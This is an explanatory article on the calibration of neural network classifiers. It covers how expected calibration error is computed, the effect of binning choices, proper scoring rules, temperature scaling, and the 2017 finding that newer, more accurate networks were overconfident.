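# Why more accurate neural classifiers became less calibrated, and how expected calibration error measures the gap

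## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. Classifiers built on neural networks usually attach a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, if a calibrated classifier labels many photographs with a probability of 80% each, about 80% of those labels are correct.

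Calibration matters whenever someone acts on a classifier's probability as well as its label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera network cannot determine with confidence whether something is blocking the road. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake, but it can do this only if the network's confidence drops when its answers become unreliable. The paper set off much of the current interest in calibration by reporting that newer, more accurate networks were overconfident where older ones had not been. Its main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), an average of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

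### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit for class k, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after division 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence is 0.67: the probability it gives to the class it predicts, which is usually the largest softmax output.

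This arithmetic does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Even a network with random weights produces positive numbers that add up to one. To check whether the score matches the frequency, one has to collect predictions made at that confidence and count how many were right.

### Calibration as a statement about frequencies

Guo and colleagues put the idea this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. The formal definition asks for the same thing at every level of confidence:

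P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The left-hand side is the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is p. The classifier is overconfident if that probability is lower than p and underconfident if it is higher. The same classifier can be both at different values of p, for example overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.6.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so no single outcome can show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) notes that two forecasters can put the chance of rain on the same day at 60% and 30% and both be calibrated, because each probability is an average over a different set of days.

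A person deciding what to do can use a calibrated forecast as they would use the true probability. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the same rule is best for someone who has only the forecast to go on, even if a better forecaster exists. With a miscalibrated forecast, the rule can lead to worse decisions. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast, someone following the rule leaves the umbrella at home on those days and incurs an average loss of 0.18, when carrying it would have reduced the average loss to 0.08.

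Calibration is averaged over a population, so a calibrated predictor can still be miscalibrated for some groups within it. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history. If those patients are few, their miscalibration barely affects the overall figures.

### Which probabilities have to be right

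With more than two classes, a classifier outputs a probability for each class. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), distinguishes three ways to check whether these probabilities are calibrated.

The definition above describes top-label calibration, also called confidence calibration. It checks only the confidence in the predicted class and ignores how the classifier divided the remaining probability among the other classes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as the most common form of calibration.

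Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be calibrated separately. Among all the inputs to which the classifier gave a 10% probability of "fox", whether or not "fox" was its prediction, 10% should be foxes.

Full-vector calibration requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match how often each class occurs. Among inputs that received 70% for one iris species, 10% for a second and 20% for a third, the three species should occur in those proportions. A classifier that meets this condition also meets the other two.

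Full-vector calibration is the natural ideal, but it is very hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. Most researchers working on neural networks therefore check only the top label, and a good result there doesn't show whether the probabilities of the other classes are calibrated.

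The term "top-label calibration" does not always mean the same thing. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reserves it for a stricter condition, in which the confidence has to be right for each predicted class separately. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often, always with 80% confidence, and is right about 90% of its cats and 70% of its dogs. It meets the ordinary condition because its overall accuracy is 80%, but not the stricter one because its accuracy for each class differs from 80%. Below, the term has its ordinary, looser sense.

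### Calibration is not accuracy

If it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. Similarly, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "class 1, 10%" is calibrated but wrong nine times out of ten.

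A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it is right 95% of the time but always reports 100% confidence, it is overconfident by five percentage points. Because the score is the same for every answer, it doesn't help identify the 5% that are wrong.

Calibration can improve or worsen as a classifier becomes more accurate. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while average confidence rises from 91% to 99%, the classifier's overconfidence grows from 1 to 4 percentage points.

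### The reliability diagram

The standard example of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1920 the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce. He sorted the forecasts into ten probability bands and counted how often rain followed in each. In the 20–29% band, rain followed 7 of 31 forecasts, or 23%, which is about right. In the 40–49% band, it followed 8 of 15, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low, though 15 is a small sample.

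Later meteorologists drew such tables as graphs, with forecast probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. These graphs are called reliability diagrams because meteorologists call calibration "reliability". In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from programmes in the United States that forecasters could state precipitation and temperature probabilities reliably.

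A reliability diagram for a neural network usually shows confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. In a diagram for weather forecasts, the horizontal axis shows the probability of one fixed event, such as rain, so a point below the diagonal can mean underconfidence. For example, if it rains on only 5% of the days given a 20% chance of rain, the point is below the diagonal, but the forecaster was not confident enough that those days would stay dry.

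Reliability diagrams are easy to misread. Guo and colleagues point out that they do not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may involve only a handful of cases. The placement of the points can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster only ever says 0% or 100% and is always right, and the diagram has two bands, split at 50%. If the points are plotted at the middle of their bands, they sit at 25% and 75% on the horizontal axis, well off the diagonal. Plotting each point at the average forecast in its band removes this error. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, added bars, computed by resampling, to help readers judge whether the observed frequencies are consistent with the forecasts.

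### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A reliability diagram needs groups of predictions, but another approach gives each prediction a penalty and averages the penalties. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known penalty because he worried that, under a badly chosen score, a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of stating what he believes. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) took the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others) and added these up over the classes. The Brier score of a prediction runs from 0, for full confidence in the right class, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one, though many later authors halve it.

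Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability p that the classifier gave to the correct class, and equals −log p. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It has no upper limit and is infinite when p is 0. Averaged over examples, NLL is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use to train most classifiers.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. To check this for NLL with two outcomes, let q be the true probability and s the probability the forecaster states. The expected penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero exactly when s = q.

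A penalty can easily fail to be proper. Suppose it were the absolute difference between the stated probability of rain, s, and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, or 0.7 − 0.4s, and minimizes it by announcing 100%.

### Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

A proper score combines calibration error, which is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, with a remainder called refinement, which depends on how well the predictions separate the outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg gave a general version of this result for forecasts of a yes-or-no event, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves it for any number of classes and every proper scoring rule.

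Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and three classes. Their classifier assigns one set of probabilities to the first four inputs and another to the other six. For the first group, the Brier calibration error is (0.9 − 0.75)² + (0.1 − 0.25)² = 0.045. Refinement is the Brier score the group would have if the classifier predicted the observed frequencies instead, which is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375.

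| Inputs | Stated probabilities | Observed frequencies | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.296 | 0.611 |
| All 10 (weighted average) | | | 0.195 | 0.517 |

The two averages add up to 0.712, the classifier's Brier score. The same predictions have an NLL of 1.12, which splits into 0.29 + 0.83. NLL uses different formulas for the two parts, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) sets out. Under NLL, the calibration error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and refinement is the entropy of the observed frequencies.

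Recalibration, which replaces the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies, would remove the 0.195 and leave the 0.517. Of that remainder, 0.45 is unavoidable even for the best possible model, because identical inputs sometimes belong to different classes. The other 0.067 arises because the six inputs in the second group are of two kinds and the classifier gives both kinds the same probabilities, so no remapping of its outputs can separate them.

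When it rains on 3 days out of 10, the forecaster who always says 30% has a Brier score of 0.42, all of it refinement. A two-class model that is right 95% of the time, whichever class it predicts, and always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.10, with only 0.005 of it from calibration error. Its NLL is infinite because the calibration term is infinite. How heavily extreme overconfidence counts therefore depends on the score. A fall in NLL or in the Brier score is also not enough to show that calibration improved, since the whole fall may come from the refinement term.

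### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to repair a network's confidence after training is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and as T grows they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A temperature below 1 pushes the largest probability towards 1. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example gave a confidence of 0.67, which falls to 0.51 with T = 2 and rises to 0.87 with T = 0.5. To choose T, one keeps the trained network fixed and finds the value that gives the lowest NLL on data held out from training.

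Changing the temperature T cannot change the predicted class. For any two classes a and b, the ratio of a's probability to b's is exp((zₐ − z_b)/T). Because T is positive, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when zₐ is greater than z_b. The class with the largest logit therefore has the largest probability at every temperature, so accuracy stays the same.

Temperature scaling also leaves refinement unchanged, at least when refinement is computed from the full list of probabilities. Inputs with identical lists still have identical lists after scaling, and inputs with different lists still have different ones, so the groups in the table above would stay the same. Over the whole population, any improvement in NLL from a new temperature therefore comes entirely from better calibration.

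Temperature scaling uses the same T for every input. Raising T lowers the confidence of every prediction (unless all the logits are equal), so for a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, the best T is a compromise. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If they don't, the temperature chosen on the held-out data may be wrong for the test data.

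## How expected calibration error is computed

A reliability diagram shows the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each level of confidence. Comparing many networks calls for a single number, and the obvious one is the average size of the gap:

true calibration error = E |P(correct | confidence) − confidence|

The E stands for the average over the predictions the classifier would make on the whole population. Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half at 0.6 and gets 65% right. Its true calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The formula takes absolute values, so the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 add up instead of offsetting each other.

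### Why a sample cannot give the true error directly

That calculation was easy because the classifier used only two levels of confidence. A softmax classifier's confidence can take practically any value between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of classes, so hardly any two predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence. Almost every level then has only one prediction, and its observed accuracy is either 1 or 0.

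Using those single-prediction accuracies gives a large calibration error even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose its confidences are all very close to 0.8, but no two are equal. The gap is about 0.2 for the 80% of predictions that are right and about 0.8 for the 20% that are wrong, so the average is about 0.32, although the true calibration error is zero. A larger sample doesn't help, because each new prediction has a different confidence.

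Kumar, Liang and Ma point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that estimating accuracy at each exact confidence level is impossible without assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, an assumption nobody can verify in practice. The usual approach is to group predictions with similar confidence and treat their confidence as identical.

### The estimator, step by step

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, introduced expected calibration error as a way to evaluate a new recalibration method. Guo and colleagues adapted it to networks with many classes. Their version has four steps:

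1. Run the classifier on n labelled test examples, and record the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, and put each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) and the mean confidence.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the bin's share of all the predictions, and add up the results.

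As a formula, with Bₘ for the predictions in bin m and |Bₘ| for their number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

When the bins are narrow and the sample is large, this sum approximates the true calibration error.

Naeini and colleagues defined ECE for yes-or-no outcomes, with ten bins. They compared the mean predicted probability of "yes" in each bin with the fraction of cases where the answer was yes. Guo and colleagues later compared confidence with accuracy and used 15 bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes using 15 equal-width bins as the most popular way to measure calibration error.

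The two definitions can disagree even when there are only two classes. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half. In the first half, 80% turn out to be yes, and in the second half, none do. Under the original definition, both bins have a gap of 0.1, so ECE is 0.1. The top-label version puts all the cases in one bin with a confidence of 0.9, because a 10% chance of yes is a 90% chance of no. The model's accuracy is 80% in the first half and 100% in the second, or 90% overall, so the top-label ECE is zero.

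Kumar and colleagues use "ECE" for the population quantity, while Roelofs and colleagues prefer to read the E as "estimated" because the binned figure is not a proper expectation. Below, ECE means the binned estimate.

### A worked example

In an example with 1,000 predictions and five confidence bins of width 0.2, no prediction has a confidence below 0.2, so the lowest bin is empty and adds nothing to the expected calibration error.

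| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.32 | 18 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.0020 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.51 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 150 | 0.71 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.0165 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.96 | 595 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.0770 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.8455 | 749 | 0.749 | 0.0965 | 0.1005 |

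ECE is 0.1005, or about 10%. The top bin accounts for more than three quarters of it because it holds 70% of the predictions, even though its gap is no larger than that of the bin below.

The contributions can also be read as counts. The confidences in the top bin add up to 672, which is how many correct answers a calibrated classifier would get there on average. This classifier got 595, which is 77 fewer. The four bins miss their expected counts by 2, 5, 16.5 and 77, for a total of 100.5 out of 1,000 predictions.

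Over the whole sample, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.0965. ECE is at least the absolute value of this difference, whatever bins are used. The difference is the sum of the bins' weighted gaps with their signs kept (−0.0020 + 0.0050 + 0.0165 + 0.0770), whereas ECE sums their absolute values, which cannot give a smaller total. With a single bin, ECE equals this lower bound. The bound can be calculated from a network's accuracy and mean confidence on the test set, without choosing any bins.

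### How gaps cancel inside a bin

Merging the two lowest occupied bins produces one bin of 150 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.447 and 64 correct answers, an accuracy of 0.427. Its gap is 0.02, and it contributes 0.003 to ECE, compared with 0.007 from the two separate bins. ECE falls from 0.1005 to 0.0965, although the predictions are the same, because the underconfidence below 0.4 cancels part of the overconfidence above it. Every remaining bin is overconfident, so ECE has reached its lower bound.

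The effect is small here, but it can be large. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon et al., 2019) gives an example with 450 predictions at a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and ECE rises to 0.465.

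Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error. They also show that for any fixed set of bins there is some population on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. Such populations are contrived, since accuracy has to swing up and down within every bin. To see whether the problem arises in practice, they recalibrated an image classifier on ImageNet and measured its remaining error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and finer bins at least doubled it. (They used squared gaps for this, but report similar findings with absolute ones.)

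However, more bins are not always better, because chance variation in small bins pushes ECE upwards. The simulations described later measure this bias. In the worked example, the lowest occupied bin holds only 50 predictions, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.07, larger than its gap of 0.04. The classifier may not be underconfident there at all, in which case merging the bins removed some noise. The top bin's gap of 0.11 is about eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

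### How many bins, and where

Splitting every bin in half never lowers ECE, for the same reason that merging bins never raises it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a typical example. On one set of about a thousand items, a model's average ECE was 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins, 0.143 with 10, 0.149 with 15 and 0.156 with 20. Two recalibration methods lowered the error, and their order was the same under every binning rule. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that, for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image, moving between 20 and 50 bins barely changed ECE for most methods.

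Equal-width bins fill very unevenly, because modern networks make most of their predictions with high confidence. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins typically account for most of the ECE. The main alternative is equal-mass bins, which are made by sorting the predictions by confidence and dividing them into bins with the same number in each.

Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, adopted equal-mass bins because their models gave mostly probabilities near 0 or 1, which left the middle bins sparse and noisy. The standard error of the accuracy in a bin with β predictions is at most 0.5/√β, so this bound is the same for every equal-mass bin. They aimed for 5,000 predictions per bin, which gives a bound of 0.007.

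However, equal-mass bins are coarse where predictions are scarce. In the worked example, four such bins would hold 250 predictions each. The lowest would contain every prediction below 0.6 and 100 of those between 0.6 and 0.8, so the underconfident and overconfident predictions would again share a bin. But two bins would lie entirely above 0.8, where most of the predictions are.

The number of equal-mass bins to use depends on the size of the test set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins for 40,000 ImageNet images, or 400 per bin. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, used 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

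The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins matters most when confidences cluster at a few values, as they do when a language model rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 and repeatedly gives the same few numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares the two methods, using ten bins each, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same answers from the same model, the two ECE values differed by up to 0.037. When the scale ran from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

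A difference of 0.037 could easily reverse a comparison between two models. Nixon and colleagues tested how stable such comparisons are by ranking recalibration methods for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement across bin counts was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. Even with equal-mass bins, the rankings depended a good deal on the number of bins.

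### Squared gaps and the worst bin

The usual ECE averages absolute gaps. *h-calibration* (2025) describes absolute gaps with equal-width bins as the most common configuration in the literature. Some researchers instead use the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages the squares with the same weights and takes the square root. In the worked example, it is 0.103.

The two versions are close there because most predictions have the same gap. They differ more when the errors are concentrated in a few predictions. Suppose one classifier is overconfident by 0.05 on every prediction, while another is overconfident by 0.5 on a tenth of its predictions and calibrated on the rest. If the second classifier's overconfident and calibrated predictions fall in separate bins, both classifiers have an ECE of 0.05, but their root-mean-square errors are 0.05 and 0.158. Roelofs and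 colleagues used squared gaps in their experiments because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm in applications.

Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Naeini and colleagues defined alongside ECE, is the largest gap in any bin. In the worked example it is 0.11. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average.

MCE does not account for how many predictions a bin holds, so it is erratic. A bin with a single wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.73 has a gap of 0.73. Guo and colleagues found that one recalibration method reduced the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network from 4.6% to 0.54% but raised its MCE from 34% to 73%. They warn that MCE seems very sensitive to the bins and is poorly suited to small test sets.

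### Measuring every class

ECE as Guo and colleagues define it measures only top-label calibration, which concerns the probability a model gives to the class it predicts. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Top-label ECE leaves out the 10%, which a doctor may care about most.

Nixon and colleagues proposed two measures that cover every class. Static calibration error (SCE) takes each class in turn, sorts all the test examples into equal-width bins by the probability they received for that class, and compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of examples that belong to the class. It then averages over the K classes:

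SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / n) × |acc(m, k) − conf(m, k)|

Here nₘₖ is the number of examples in bin m for class k, conf(m, k) is their mean predicted probability for that class, and acc(m, k) is the share that belong to it. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses the same calculation with equal-mass bins. Each bin holds the same number of examples, so ACE is the unweighted average of the gaps between acc(m, k) and conf(m, k) over all bins and classes.

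SCE and ACE are on a different scale from top-label ECE. For a single class, the weighted gaps add up to at most the class's mean predicted probability plus its actual frequency. The probabilities and the frequencies each sum to 1 over all K classes, so SCE and ACE, which average over the classes, can be at most 2/K. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that limit is 0.002, so a tiny value is not evidence of good calibration. Because most of the probabilities in the average are close to zero, Nixon and colleagues also tried leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01.

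The choice of measure can change which recalibration method looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight methods to the same CIFAR-10 network. Temperature scaling ranked first under ECE but fourth under SCE, behind a first-place method that recalibrates each class separately. Because they compared the methods on only one network, this result doesn't show how often the ranking changes.

The names of these metrics are also used inconsistently. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program for SCE pools the classes instead of treating them separately, so it computes a different quantity from the one Nixon and colleagues defined. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* uses "ACE" for a top-level average that gives every non-empty bin the same weight, regardless of how many predictions it holds.

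### What an ECE of 5% tells a user

An ECE of 5% means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of five percentage points across bins, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the whole test set can't be larger than the ECE, so if this classifier is right on 80% of the test set, its mean confidence must be between 75% and 85%.

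ECE does not show the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the true calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, and binned ECE can be split the same way. In the worked example, the overconfident bins contribute 0.0985 and the underconfident bin contributes 0.0020. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference, 0.0965, is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. Readers can therefore calculate both parts when mean confidence and accuracy are reported with ECE.

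An ECE of 5% is an average, so a classifier that is badly overconfident on a tenth of its predictions can have the same ECE as one that is slightly overconfident on all of them. The practical importance of five points of overconfidence also depends on the confidence level. At 60% confidence, 45% of the answers are wrong instead of 40%, while at 99% confidence, 6% are wrong instead of 1%, which is six times as many errors as the user expects.

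A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores aren't useful. For example, a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero.

A difference in ECE may matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers whose user could reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty, for instance by sending a scan to a doctor. One classifier had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the predictions.

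## Comparisons of older and newer networks

A 2005 comparison of ten kinds of classifier found that neural networks were among the best calibrated, which gave researchers good reason to trust the probabilities they produced. In 2017, Guo and colleagues contrasted that finding with their own results for newer networks.

### Neural networks in 2005

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tested models on eight yes-or-no problems, such as telling the letter O from the other 25 letters. Two of the problems were medical and one came from the Stanford Linear Accelerator. They trained every model on 4,000 cases, each with 14 to 200 attributes, and used test sets of 4,366 to 35,222 cases. For each problem, they sorted the predicted probabilities of "yes" into ten bins and drew a reliability diagram.

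The points for the neural networks lay close to the diagonal, and recalibration seemed able to help slightly on only one of the eight problems. Other methods were much less calibrated on the same data. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave too few probabilities near 0 and 1, while naive Bayes gave too many.

However, the researchers trained networks "of many sizes", and each diagram shows the best-calibrated one they found for that problem, so the selection favours good calibration. Another of their experiments is less affected by this because they chose the models by squared error or NLL instead. They then recalibrated each model with Platt scaling, which passes its score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. This greatly improved the probabilities of boosted trees and support vector machines but made those of neural networks slightly worse. Squared error includes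 calibration error, so badly calibrated networks should have improved.

### LeNet and ResNet on CIFAR-100

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of the layers. They trained both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on another 10,000.

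The ResNet had a lower error rate than LeNet (30.6% against 44.9%) but more than three times the ECE (16.53% against 4.85%). LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

The 30.6% error comes from the paper's opening figure. The paper's table of test errors lists 27.83% for a 110-layer ResNet on the same dataset, so the two numbers probably come from different training runs. The comparisons below use 27.83%, which is from the same set of results as the ECE values.

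Although the ResNet was overconfident, its probabilities were better overall than LeNet's. Its NLL was 1.50, compared with LeNet's 1.66, because its better refinement outweighed its worse calibration.

### The other datasets

Guo and colleagues measured 19 combinations of network and dataset. "SD" marks networks trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training.

| Dataset (classes) | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
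|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| | ResNet-110 (SD) | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.60% |
| | Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% |
| | DenseNet-40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| | ResNet-110 (SD) | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% |
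| | DenseNet-40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | DenseNet-161 | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds (200) | ResNet-50 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars (196) | ResNet-50 | 14.28% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| House numbers, SVHN (10) | ResNet-152 (SD) | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| News articles, 20 News (20) | DAN-3 | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| News articles, Reuters (8) | DAN-3 | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |
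| Film reviews, SST (2) | TreeLSTM | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Film reviews, SST (5) | TreeLSTM | 49.50% | 6.71% | 2.56% |

Miscalibration also occurred in text classifiers with different architectures. DAN-3, which averages word representations, and TreeLSTM, which processes a sentence along its parse tree, had an ECE of 6% to 8% in most of the last four rows.

LeNet is the only older design in the table, so the table compares old and new designs only on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The difference in ECE is large on CIFAR-100 but small on CIFAR-10, where LeNet's ECE was 3.02%, compared with 3.28% for DenseNet-40 and 4.60% for ResNet-110.

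Accurate networks have less room to be overconfident. Confidence can't go above 100%, so mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. ResNet-110 misclassified only 6.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and its ECE was about three quarters of that error rate. LeNet's error rate was 15.57%, but its ECE was only a fifth of that. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about SVHN and Reuters, where ECE was below 1% but the error rates were also very low.

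On both CIFAR datasets, the two most accurate of the four newer networks, DenseNet-40 and the ResNet with stochastic depth, also had the two lowest ECEs. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but the paper's well-known pattern, in which more accurate networks are less calibrated, appears only when LeNet is included.

Calibration also depended heavily on the dataset. ResNet-152 is deeper than ResNet-110, yet its ECE on ImageNet was a third of ResNet-110's on CIFAR-100. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the number of training images (1.3 million for ImageNet).

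### What a single temperature repaired

Temperature scaling reduced the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and LeNet's from 4.85% to 2.02%. The ResNet then had the lower ECE, but the difference is small enough that sampling noise could account for much of it.

Since temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, most of the ResNet's miscalibration must have come from logits that were too large by the same factor. Correcting this lowers some confidences by more percentage points than others. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.91, while one of 0.60 falls to 0.55.

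More flexible corrections did no better. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, 200 parameters in total for CIFAR-100, so it can lower the confidence of some classes much more than others. But the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and the ResNet's ECE was 1.32%. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that a single number described almost all of the correction.

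Matrix scaling, which also lets the logit of one class affect the probability of another, has 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100. It raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small validation set of 5,000 images. The result therefore doesn't rule out more complicated miscalibration.

Temperature scaling did not always give the lowest ECE. On the car photographs, its ECE was 2.35%, compared with 1.74% for histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. On 20 News, temperature scaling left an ECE of 4.11%, and on Reuters it did not lower the ECE.

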